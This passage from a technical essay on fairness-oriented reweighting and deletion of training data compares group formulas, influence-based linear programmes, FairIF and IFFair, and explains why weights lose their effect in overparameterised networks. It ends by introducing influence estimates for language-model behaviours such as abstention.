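The effective sample size, which measures the precision left after uneven weighting, is about 828. Deletion can also remove the association, but only by shrinking the larger cells. Keeping both the 60:40 split between pronouns and the even split between subjects requires cutting the four cells to 150, 150, 100 and 100, for a total of 500 sentences. Keeping only the even split between subjects leaves 600. The deletion that keeps the most sentences leaves 750, but it removes 250 of the 300 sentences about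 women in the arts, and "she" then appears in only a fifth of the corpus. Standard errors rise by about 10% with weighting and 41% with the deletion that leaves 500 sentences.

Weighting has a much larger advantage here than in the earlier examples, where a few documents accounted for most of the bias. The association is spread across the whole corpus, so deletion has to remove a large share of the documents.

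Some training programs don't accept weights, so Kamiran and Calders also tried *resampling*, which changes how many copies of each example the training set contains. Their uniform version draws examples at random, with replacement, until each cell reaches its weighted number. On the 1,000 sentences, this would leave out about 400 and repeat many others. Their preferential version duplicates or removes the examples nearest the boundary between yes and no, where they expect discrimination to have changed the label most often.

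They compared these methods on three datasets, including Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Weighting and uniform resampling both reduced the demographic parity gap with a moderate loss of accuracy. Preferential resampling offered a better trade-off than either, so choosing the right examples mattered more than whether the method used weights or copies. It cut a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. According to another of their formulas, changing the tree's predictions at random to get the same reduction would have lowered accuracy by at least 3.1 points.

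The formula can also harm the group it seems to help. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) applied it to simulated medical data with accurate labels. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting raised the classifier's rate of missed cases in the minority by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in this rate between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the minority doing worse.

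The weights explain why. The overall disease rate is 10.7%, so the formula gives sick people in the minority a weight of 0.107/0.135, or 0.79, and sick people in the majority a weight of 1.07. The overall rate is always closer to the majority's rate, so the minority's weights move further from 1. If the minority's 6-point rise in missed cases was three quarters of the improvement in the gap, the majority's missed cases fell by about 2 points. In a population of 10,000, that is about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 16 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the six types of classifier Ionescu and colleagues tested, so someone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement.

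The same weights could be appropriate if the labels were wrong. When doctors overlook cases in one group, that group's recorded rate is too low, and the formula partly corrects it. One therefore has to decide whether the association in the data is real or an error before using the formula.

### A weight for each example

The group formula gives all 400 sentences about men in science the same weight, even though some contribute much more to the classifier's bias than others. *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) calculates a separate weight for each example. Li and Liu suspect that much of the bias comes from individual labels that past decision-makers got wrong, and they want to reduce the weight of those examples and leave the rest alone.

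Their method needs two influence estimates per example, both measured on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. One is the example's differential bias $\beta_k$, which here is how much it adds to the fairness gap. The other, $u_k$, is how much the model's loss would rise if one deleted the example. A negative $u_k$ means that the model would do better without it. Write $\gamma_k = 1-\lambda_k$ for the part of the example's weight to take away, and $B$ for the current gap. The weights then come from a *linear programme*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers:

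$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_k \gamma_k \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_k \gamma_k\,\beta_k = B \\
& \sum_k \gamma_k\,u_k \le 0 \\
& 0 \le \gamma_k \le 1
\end{aligned}$$

The objective minimises the total reduction in weight. The first constraint closes the predicted gap, and the second prevents the predicted loss from rising. The limits on $\gamma_k$ keep every weight between 0 and 1, so the method never upweights an example. Li and Liu saw no clear benefit from allowing weights above 1.

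An invented case with a gap of 0.055 and three examples shows how the constraints interact:

| Example | Adds to the gap, $\beta_k$ | Rise in loss if deleted, $u_k$ | Weight without the loss constraint | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.83 | 0 |
| R | 0.02 | −0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Without the loss constraint, the optimal solution deletes P, which adds most to the gap, and slightly reduces the weight of Q. But P is useful to the model, so the loss would rise by about 0.018. With the constraint, the programme deletes Q and halves the weight of P. This also closes the gap, and the effects of the two changes on the loss cancel out.

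Only one of the three final weights lies strictly between 0 and 1, which is typical. If a linear programme like this has a solution, it has an optimal one with no more intermediate weights than constraints, not counting the limits on each weight. Standard solvers normally return such a solution. Li and Liu's programme has two constraints, so at least 22,620 of the 22,622 training records they used from Adult would have a weight of exactly 0 or 1. The method, which they describe as reweighting, is therefore very close to deleting a carefully chosen set of examples.

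Minimising the sum of the *squares* of $\gamma_k$ would give many intermediate weights. The solution then has the form

$$\lambda_k = 1 - \eta\,\beta_k + \mu\,u_k$$

with weights outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest limit. This is McGovern's rule with an adjustable strength $\eta$ and an extra term that protects examples the model needs.

### What "no utility cost" means

Li and Liu prove that some set of weights reduces the fairness gap without raising the loss. Changing the weights changes the model's parameters, and the fairness gap and the loss each fall fastest in a particular direction. Unless those directions are exactly opposite, some change in the parameters reduces the gap without raising the loss. If the training examples are varied enough, a combination of weights can produce that change. Some of these weights might exceed 1, but lowering all the weights by the same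 amount doesn't affect the parameters, so one can lower them all until none does.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The influence formula is accurate, which requires a loss with a single minimum, finished training and small changes in weight.
- The examples' gradients span every direction in which the parameters can move. This takes at least as many examples as parameters.
- The gradients of the gap and the loss aren't parallel, and the gap still has room to fall.

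Even then, the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be far too small to close the gap. "Utility" in the theorem is the predicted loss on the validation set, while users usually care about accuracy on new data. The theorem also doesn't remove the conflict between demographic parity and accuracy. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have a demographic parity gap of about 20 points.

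If no set of weights closes the whole gap, Li and Liu reduce it as far as possible while limiting the total weight removed. They also tune both of the linear programme's constraints on the validation set to allow for errors in the influence estimates. For equality of opportunity on Adult, the tuned programme aimed to close only half of the gap and required the predicted loss to fall by at least a fifth of the largest possible reduction.

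They tested the method with logistic regression, a simple classifier that satisfies the assumptions well, on four datasets of between 1,000 and 45,222 records. One was Adult, and the others covered reoffending by criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime in US communities, and credit risk in Germany. On the two largest they also used a small neural network, reweighting the data for its last layer only. In most cases the gap shrank while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but in a few accuracy fell a little.

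Later retests were less favourable. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2024) reports that Li and Liu's method reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.0 point on Adult, 0.8 on COMPAS and 3.5 on the German data. The German figure is weak evidence, because it would amount to seven people in a test set of 200. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what appears to be the same method under the name CostFree. The version aimed at demographic parity lost between 0.3 and 2.5 points of accuracy on four datasets. A version aimed at equal false-positive rates, the share of true noes that the classifier labels yes, lost at most 0.3 points. The claim of "no utility cost" is therefore roughly right for metrics that compare error rates, but less so for demographic parity, as the theory predicts.

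### Three other ways to use influence estimates

FairIF also sets weights by influence, but it can raise them above 1. It targets *equalised odds*, which requires both groups to have the same true-positive and true-negative rates. Wang and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared predicted gaps in these two rates and a penalty on the size of the weight changes, and then retrain. The penalty spreads the changes over many examples, so this method does use intermediate weights.

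FairIF needs group labels only for the validation set, which is useful when collecting them for every training example would be expensive or illegal. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier methods, but Li and Liu's programme also uses group labels only from its validation set.

FairIF produced weights with patterns similar to those of the group formula, but without group labels for the training data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men are rare and blond women are common. FairIF increased the weights of many portraits of blond men and reduced those of blond women. When Wang and colleagues applied it to pretrained image networks, accuracy changed by no more than 0.4% and the gap in equality of opportunity fell by between 8% and 78%, depending on the network and dataset.

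In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues only drop examples. They rank the training examples by their effect on a fairness gap and choose how many to drop by checking the gap on a validation set. They considered continuous weights but decided against them because they would take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret. Instead of retraining, they use the influence formula to predict how dropping the examples would change the parameters, then apply that change directly to the trained model.

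Sattigeri and colleagues tested the method with a small neural network on Adult and on a dataset about public health insurance in California. Removing the estimated influence of a few hundred examples cut the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.22 to 0.01 on the insurance data, without a large loss of accuracy. They also tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. The groups were comments that mention Muslims and comments that don't. The classifier was a small network on top of BERT, an older language model whose parameters stayed fixed.

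IFFair has two versions. IFFair-Uniform finds the examples whose influence on the two groups has opposite signs and gives them all the same weight, between 0 and 1. IFFair-Diverse solves a linear programme much like Li and Liu's, also with two constraints, so nearly all of its weights should be exactly 0 or 1.

The next table shows results from all these methods. The equalised odds gap is the average of the gaps in the true-positive and true-negative rates. Sattigeri and colleagues report the sum of the two gaps, so the table gives half their figure. Their accuracy figures are averages of the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones, so guessing would score 50%.

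| Method | Data and model | Bias metric | Gap before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu, retested by Wang and colleagues | Adult, logistic regression | Equalised odds | 0.302 → 0.269 | 69.8% → 68.8% |
| FairIF | Adult, logistic regression | Equalised odds | 0.302 → 0.170 | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| FairIF | CelebA, image network | Equalised odds | 0.249 → 0.122 | 95.4% → 95.4% |
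| Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife | CivilComments, BERT | Equalised odds | 0.163 → 0.063 | 59.3% → 59.8% |
| Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife | CivilComments, BERT | Demographic parity | 0.261 → 0.008 | 59.3% → 58.6% |
| IFFair-Diverse | Adult, neural network | Equalised odds | 0.202 → 0.142 | 84.2% → 84.1% |
| IFFair-Diverse | COMPAS, neural network | Equalised odds | 0.282 → 0.118 | 62.0% → 61.7% |

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the baselines are also weak. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult would be right about 75% of the time, so the 69.8% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests an unusual set-up. The BERT classifier is only about 9 points better than guessing, so it has little accuracy to lose.

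Still, the method that only drops examples lost as little accuracy as the others, which suggests that partial weights are not what protects accuracy. The closest to a direct test is a comparison of the two versions of IFFair. IFFair-Uniform can use a partial weight, while IFFair-Diverse almost always deletes an example or leaves it alone. With logistic regression, IFFair-Uniform more than halved the gap in 17 of 28 combinations of dataset and metric, and IFFair-Diverse did so in 19. IFFair-Diverse was also more accurate on five of the seven datasets. The comparison is rough, because the two versions choose different examples and Yang and colleagues give a single score for each result, with no spread across seeds. But it does not support the idea that partial weights work better than deletion.

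There is better evidence for choosing individual examples over applying a group formula. Yang and colleagues also tested a formula that gives each of the four combinations of group and label the same total weight. With a neural network on COMPAS, the formula reduced the equalised odds gap to 0.076, further than IFFair did, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points, compared with 0.3 for IFFair. On Adult, the formula reduced accuracy by 4.0 points and slightly increased the demographic parity gap, from 0.193 to 0.202.

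### Several bias metrics at once

A linear programme can handle several bias metrics by adding a constraint for each. If $\beta_k^{(m)}$ is example $k$'s contribution to metric $m$ and $B^{(m)}$ is that metric's current gap, the constraints are

$$\sum_k \gamma_k\,\beta_k^{(m)} = B^{(m)} \qquad \text{for every metric } m$$

Each added constraint allows one more example to have a partially reduced weight, so even with ten metrics nearly every example is either deleted or left unchanged. Each added constraint also leaves fewer possible solutions, so more total weight usually has to be removed.

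If the metrics conflict too strongly, no set of weights satisfies every constraint, and the solver reports that the problem has no solution. This is useful because it forces someone to decide which gap matters most or how much of each gap to accept. For example, they could cap the gap in missed cases at 2 points and then reduce the demographic parity gap as far as that cap allows.

Adding the metrics into one score can hide such a conflict. IFFair-Uniform divides each gap by its original value and minimises the sum, so with two metrics the score starts at 2. If one gap falls to 20% of its original size and the other grows to 130%, the score still improves to 1.5. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, IFFair reduced all four of their metrics on all seven datasets, so the metrics didn't conflict there. But reducing every gap is much easier than closing them all, and only closing them all runs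 into the mathematical limits.

Those limits can be easy to miss. Wang and colleagues state that if both groups have the same true-positive rate and the same true-negative rate, the classifier is also equally accurate for both. This isn't true in general. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two groups whose correct answer is yes, the gap in accuracy is

$$\bigl|\,(p_0 - p_1)(\text{TPR} - \text{TNR})\,\bigr|$$

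where TPR and TNR are the shared true-positive and true-negative rates. With shares of 60% and 40%, a true-positive rate of 90% and a true-negative rate of 70%, the classifier is right 82% of the time for one group and 78% for the other. FairIF's results on Adult fit this pattern. The equalised odds gap fell by 44%, but the accuracy gap fell only from 17.4 to 15.3 points.

A programme can also satisfy a fairness constraint by making the better-served group worse off, as the group formula did in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues. The constraint on the overall loss doesn't prevent this, because improvement for one group can offset harm to the other. A separate constraint for each group, requiring that its predicted number of missed cases doesn't rise, would prevent it. FairIF, IFFair and Li and Liu's programme all lack such constraints.

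The group formula handles extra groups and labels by adding cells to the table, but the cells soon contain few examples. Ten groups and ten subjects make 100 cells. A cell with two examples may get a very large weight, and those two examples then largely determine what the model learns about that combination. An empty cell has no weight because the formula would divide by zero, so only new text can fill it.

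### Text without labels

Most text for training embeddings and language models has no group or subject labels. Word lists could provide rough labels, such as "he" or "she" and science or arts, but many articles mention both men and women or cover several subjects. A classifier could assign the labels instead, but its mistakes, which are often worse for minority dialects, would carry over into the weights. The test on CivilComments avoided this problem because human annotators had marked both the toxic comments and those that mention Muslims.

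Deleting the group information from the text doesn't solve the problem either. When Kamiran and Calders removed the sex column from the Adult data, a decision tree's demographic parity gap barely changed, from 16.5 to 16.7 points. The gap fell from 34.9 to 17.9 points on Dutch census data. Other columns, such as occupation or marital status, can reveal a person's sex. Removing "he" and "she" from a newspaper would likewise leave names, job titles and many other clues.

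The two fairness measures also don't apply to next-word prediction. A language model predicting the next word gives no yes-or-no answers whose rates could be compared between groups, and an open-ended prompt has no single correct response, which equality of opportunity requires. Both measures can apply again when someone uses the finished model as a classifier, but the pre-training weights are fixed by then.

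The linear programme works with any bias metric for which one can estimate each document's contribution, including a WEAT effect size, and the loss on ordinary text can replace the classifier's loss. For GloVe, Brunet and colleagues' method already provides the $\beta_k$, and a similar calculation could provide the $u_k$. The theorem about utility is harder to extend. A large neural network's loss has many minima, and a model with seven billion parameters would need at least seven billion varied training examples to meet the assumption about gradients. Document weights that reduce the bias without reducing utility might still exist, but one would have to retrain the model to find out, and if the network trains long enough to fit every example, the document weights may end up having no effect.

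## Why weights can lose their effect in neural networks

There are three ways to apply a document weight when training a neural network. *Loss scaling* multiplies the document's loss by the weight. *Weighted sampling* changes how often training draws the document. *Masking* gives some of the document's words a weight of 0, as token filtering did with medical terms. With loss scaling or weighted sampling, a network large enough to fit every training example can reach nearly the same solution whatever the weights are, as long as they are positive. Deletion still changes the result, because the network no longer has to fit the deleted document.

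### Loss scaling and weighted sampling

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on a few randomly drawn examples. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of document $k$'s loss, and suppose the $n$ weights average 1. Loss scaling draws every document with probability $1/n$ and multiplies its gradient by $\lambda_k$. Weighted sampling draws document $k$ with probability $\lambda_k/n$ and leaves its gradient alone. Both have the same expected gradient, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k g_k$, but the average squared length of the gradient differs:

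$$\text{scaling: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k^2\,\lVert g_k\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{sampling: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k\,\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

If all the gradients have the same length, the figure for loss scaling is larger by a factor of $n$ divided by the effective sample size. Uneven weights therefore make training with loss scaling noisier.

The noise can ruin a training run. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) constructed a problem in which 10% of the examples should count for 60% of the loss, so each needs a weight of 6. A model that started near the best solution stayed there with sampling, but jumped to a worse one within a few steps with loss scaling. Their stability conditions imply that the best solution is stable for step sizes up to 2 with sampling, but only up to 1/3 with loss scaling.

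This is mainly a problem for weights well above 1. When $\lambda_k$ is below 1, $\lambda_k^2$ is even smaller, so loss scaling can be the less noisy method if the down-weighted documents have the largest gradients.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, compared loss scaling with sampling on translation from English into Czech (56 million sentence pairs) and Romanian (600,000). The variance of the gradient's length was 2.25 with loss scaling and 0.62 with sampling. The model also learned faster with sampling, although both methods eventually reached the same validation loss.

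The drawback of sampling is that it repeats heavily weighted examples. In an experiment with Romanian and French, one setting gave Romanian a weight of about 20 and French about 0.7, so training used each Romanian pair about 29 times as often as each French one. The model overfitted the Romanian text before it had finished learning French.

In a single pass through a corpus, sampling documents with a weight of 0.5 leaves out a random half of them, which is a form of deletion. Keeping every document requires scaling each document's loss by its weight, or making several passes with a new sample each time.

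### How a positive weight drops out

The weighted loss is a sum of non-negative terms $\lambda_k L(z_k,\theta)$. If some setting of the parameters brings every $L(z_k,\theta)$ to zero, that setting minimises the sum for any positive weights. The weights affect which parameters minimise the sum only when reducing the loss on some documents means increasing it on others.

Logistic regression shows this most clearly. Suppose a classifier sorts documents into arts and science by a single number $x$. Two arts documents lie at 0 and 1, and two science documents at 3 and 6. The classifier learns a threshold $c$ and a slope $s$, and its loss on a correctly classified document at distance $d$ from the threshold is $\log(1+e^{-sd})$. Any threshold between 1 and 3 classifies all four correctly. A steeper slope then lowers every loss, so the slope keeps increasing during training and never reaches a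 final value.

Now give the science document at 3 a weight of $\lambda$. Once the slope is steep, only the documents nearest the threshold still have a noticeable loss, and for a given slope the best threshold is about

$$c \approx 2 + \frac{\ln(1/\lambda)}{2s}$$

The weight moves the threshold by an amount that shrinks as the slope grows:

| Weight of the document at 3 | Threshold at slope 5 | Threshold at slope 50 | Limit |
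|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.23 | 2.02 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.47 | 2.05 | 2 |
| 0 (deleted) | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.5 |

A new document at 2.5 counts as science for every positive weight in the table, but as arts after deletion. The limit is the *maximum-margin* solution, which puts the threshold as far as possible from the nearest document on each side. This solution depends on the documents' positions but not on their weights.

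The weight's effect fades slowly because the gradient that increases the slope shrinks exponentially as the slope grows. The slope therefore rises only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared error, where the parameters do settle at final values. "ERM" is ordinary unweighted training. In a linear model, each training step adds a combination of the training examples to the parameters. The weights change how much of each example is added, but if there are more parameters than examples and no example is a combination of the others, only one total combination fits every example. Weighted and unweighted training therefore end at the same parameters. The result also covers weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive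 values.

They extended the proof to very wide neural networks, where the difference in predictions shrinks towards zero as the width grows. For the logistic loss, their result for wide networks requires a penalty on large parameters. The proofs also assume very long training, and ordinary networks may not behave like extremely wide ones.

### How long the effect lasts in practice

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first showed that the effect of weights can fade in realistic networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the heavily weighted class dominated the predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer depended clearly on the weights.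 Removing images from one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

The same pattern appeared with BERT on a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. But with the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to stabilise. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they may never notice the problem.

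In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) found that the weights' effect on cats and dogs had disappeared after about 230 passes. Vo also trained two models on two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. The weights still determined the logistic regression model's boundary after 10,000 passes, but a small neural network that could separate the crescents ended up making the same predictions whatever the weights.

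Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain that weights change the order in which a network learns but not its end state. They trained a network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it told the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights.

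### Reweighting compared with subsampling

The loss of a weight's effect matters most when a network can use a shortcut for most examples and memorise the rest. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. A hair-colour classifier can rely on signs of gender and memorise those few men, which leaves it poor at recognising blond hair on other men. Researchers measure this problem by *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst.

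In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues weighted the groups in CelebA equally and varied the size of the network. The smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while the largest ones fitted the training data perfectly but got over 60% wrong. *Subsampling*, which deletes random examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, cut a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%. It used 3.4% of the images, and its average error of 11.1% was about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

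That comparison makes deletion look much better than weighting, but careful tuning removes most of the difference. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on four datasets, with 50 combinations of settings for each method. The datasets included Waterbirds, which contains photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper's reweighting changed how often examples were sampled instead of scaling their losses.

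| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Reweighting groups | Subsampling groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Average with weak regularisation and no early stopping | 64.1% | 66.4% | 77.3% |

With tuning, reweighting and subsampling were within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset. Without early stopping and strong regularisation, reweighting lost 12 points and subsampling only 1.5. Subsampling also took about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for reweighting.

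The similarity arises partly because training of the best reweighted model for CelebA stopped after three passes. By then, sampling had drawn only 44% of the majority examples, which in effect deleted the rest.

Idrissi and colleagues also tried balancing only the classes, such as toxic and harmless comments, without using group labels. Subsampling the classes gave an average worst-group accuracy of 69.6%, below ordinary training, while reweighting them gave 76.2%. Random deletion can remove many of the few examples from an unlabelled rare group. The subsampling experiments deleted examples at random to balance the data, so they provide little evidence about deleting the documents with the highest bias scores.

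Recent work still finds benefits from uneven weights. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports better worst-group performance from weights that differ even within a group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method for guessing which examples belong to minority groups and sampling them more often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, but this is one run on one dataset, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on the same dataset with well-tuned ordinary training.

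### Keeping the effect of a weight

**Early stopping** ends training before the weights lose their effect, but it works only if the stopping point is chosen using the right metric. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the stopping point and other settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, reweighting lost 17.2 points of worst-group accuracy and subsampling lost 10.4. For document weights, the bias metric should be tracked during training, along with the loss on ordinary text. Zhai and colleagues caution that earlier comparisons on real applications found little gain from reweighting even with early stopping.

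**Stronger regularisation** usually means an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss. In the four-document example, the penalty stops the slope from growing, so the term $\ln(1/\lambda)/(2s)$ never vanishes. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method that raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. With ordinary regularisation, the method failed in networks that fitted all the data, but a stronger L2 penalty or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on three tasks.

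For the weights to keep their effect, the penalty has to be strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network's squared-error loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. In Vo's experiments, the L2 penalty helped when the classes were balanced but made no difference when they weren't.

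A drawback of both remedies is that the same weight can have different effects. A weight of 0.1 shifts the threshold by 0.23 at one slope and 0.02 at another, so the stopping time or penalty matters as much as the weight. Anyone who changes the stopping time or penalty has to choose the weights again.

**A different loss** can make the weights matter however long training continues. The logistic loss falls exponentially with distance from the threshold, so a constant factor such as 0.1 soon becomes irrelevant. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/(sd)$. With this loss, lowering the weight of the document at 3 in the example from 1 to 0.1 moves the best threshold from 2.04 to 2.55, even when the slope is arbitrarily steep. Other losses rescale the classifier's scores for each class or group,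 but they require labels that most training text lacks.

Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, which often has fewer parameters than there are training examples. When it does, the model can't fit every example, so the weights keep their effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights in this case.

### Where weights should keep working

GloVe avoids the problem because its document weights change the counts before training starts. A lower weight on the Strand obituary lowers the target $\log X_{ij}$ for "he" and "astronomy", so even a model that fitted every entry perfectly would reflect the weight. The factor $f$ for pairs of words would lose its effect under a perfect fit, because it only multiplies the error. But GloVe can't fit every entry, since a common word has thousands of neighbours and only a few hundred numbers in its vector.

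Language models often have to compromise as well. Suppose ten documents contain the words "the astronomer said that", and "he" comes next in eight of them and "she" in two. If nothing earlier in the text distinguishes them, the best prediction gives "he" a probability of 80%. Giving the eight documents a weight of 0.5 lowers this to 67%, and more training doesn't remove the difference. In practice the earlier text usually distinguishes the documents, so a large model that trains on them many times can memorise each continuation.

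Weights should keep most of their effect in pretraining that uses each document about once. Each document then contributes to one step, in proportion to its weight, and the model never trains on it again to reduce the remaining loss. This is a prediction from the theory, since the experiments in which weights lost their effect all repeated their data many times. Weights are more likely to lose their effect in fine-tuning on a small dataset for dozens of passes, or in pretraining that repeats a limited corpus.

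### Down-weighting what a simple model already gets right

Some methods choose weights with a deliberately limited "bias model" instead of influence estimates. If a model that can use only a shortcut gets an example right, the main model would probably learn that shortcut from the example, so the example receives a lower weight. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, took a similar approach when fine-tuning BERT, reducing the influence of phrases that correlated strongly with one label. The resulting classifiers were less likely to label tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive.

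A recent test comes from Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*. The task is to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, words such as "nobody" often signal a contradiction, so a model can guess from the hypothesis alone. Mathew trained such a model and set each example's weight to

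$$\lambda_k \propto \frac{1}{q_k^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

where $q_k$ is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. After two passes through about 549,000 examples, accuracy was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% for ordinary training. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, but the other results are hard to interpret. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.80% in others. The difference matters because a model that answered everything correctly would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right. The weights therefore removed all the excess agreement if the figure is 45.80%, but there was no excess to remove if it is 57.7%. Mathew also cites typical weights of 0.3 and 2.8,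 a ratio of about 9.3, but with three possible answers the formula can't produce a ratio above 5.2. The chart comparing different exponents is a simulation.

The formula also lowers the weight of examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident and wrong, which are the ones that best show the shortcut failing.

This only scales the loss, despite the title. A *product of experts* multiplies the probabilities of the main model and a bias model during training, then discards the bias model. If the bias model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the main model is undecided between three answers, the combined probability is also 90%. The remaining error is 0.10, instead of 0.67 for the main model alone, so the main model learns little from that example. Another method, BLIND, needs no prior knowledge of the shortcut, because its second model learns to predict when the main model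 will succeed.

The main objection to all these methods is that an easy example can still contain useful information. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, tested four bias models on question-answering datasets, including one that received only the question word and one that received no question at all. For 61.9% of the questions in the widely used SQuAD dataset, at least one of the four models answered correctly. Down-weighting all of those examples would reduce the influence of most of the training data.

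Their solution lowers an example's weight only if every bias model gets it right, which happened for only 3.4% of SQuAD. It also lowers weights less for shortcuts that work throughout a dataset, because otherwise there would be too little left to learn from. When they trained on another dataset, Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 64.9% on that dataset and from 34.0% to 35.7% on average across six others. Some of the gain may come from a teacher model whose predictions they also used in training.

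*Annealing* is another way to keep the useful information. It starts with strong weights and moves them back towards 1, so that every example eventually counts in full. Li, Xu and colleagues did this with sampling weights for languages with little training data. Their models translated these languages as well as models trained with constant weights did, and scored 1.5 points higher on a standard scale of translation quality for languages with more data. They didn't test annealing on social bias, where returning to full weight could let the model relearn the association that the early weights had suppressed.

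## Weighting and deletion tested on language models

Reweighting a language model's training data means estimating each document's effect, changing the weights and training again, as with GloVe. Every step is harder with a language model, and the results so far are mostly discouraging. Deleting or upweighting the examples with the highest estimated effects has often changed a model no more reliably than doing the same to random examples. But most of these tests targeted refusals, toxicity or style, and hardly any targeted a social bias.

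### A stand-in for the bias metric

An influence function needs the slope of the bias metric with respect to the model's parameters. The WEAT effect size has this slope because it is a smooth formula. But people usually judge a language model by grading the text it writes, and those grades have no such slope. Researchers therefore collect a *query set*, a list of prompts with responses that show the behaviour in question, and measure the probability the model assigns to those responses instead.

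Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied *abstention*, a model's tendency to decline questions that it can't reliably answer. They paired 300 such questions with short replies that decline to answer. With $x_j$ for a question, $y_j$ for its reply, $T_j$ for the number of tokens in the reply and $M$ for the number of pairs, their stand-in is

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_j}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)$$

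The influence score $I_k$ of training example $k$ is the number of training examples, $n$, times the estimate of differential bias derived earlier, with $f$ in place of the bias metric. To first order, giving the example a weight of 2 changes $f$ by $I_k/n$, and deleting it changes $f$ by $-I_k/n$.

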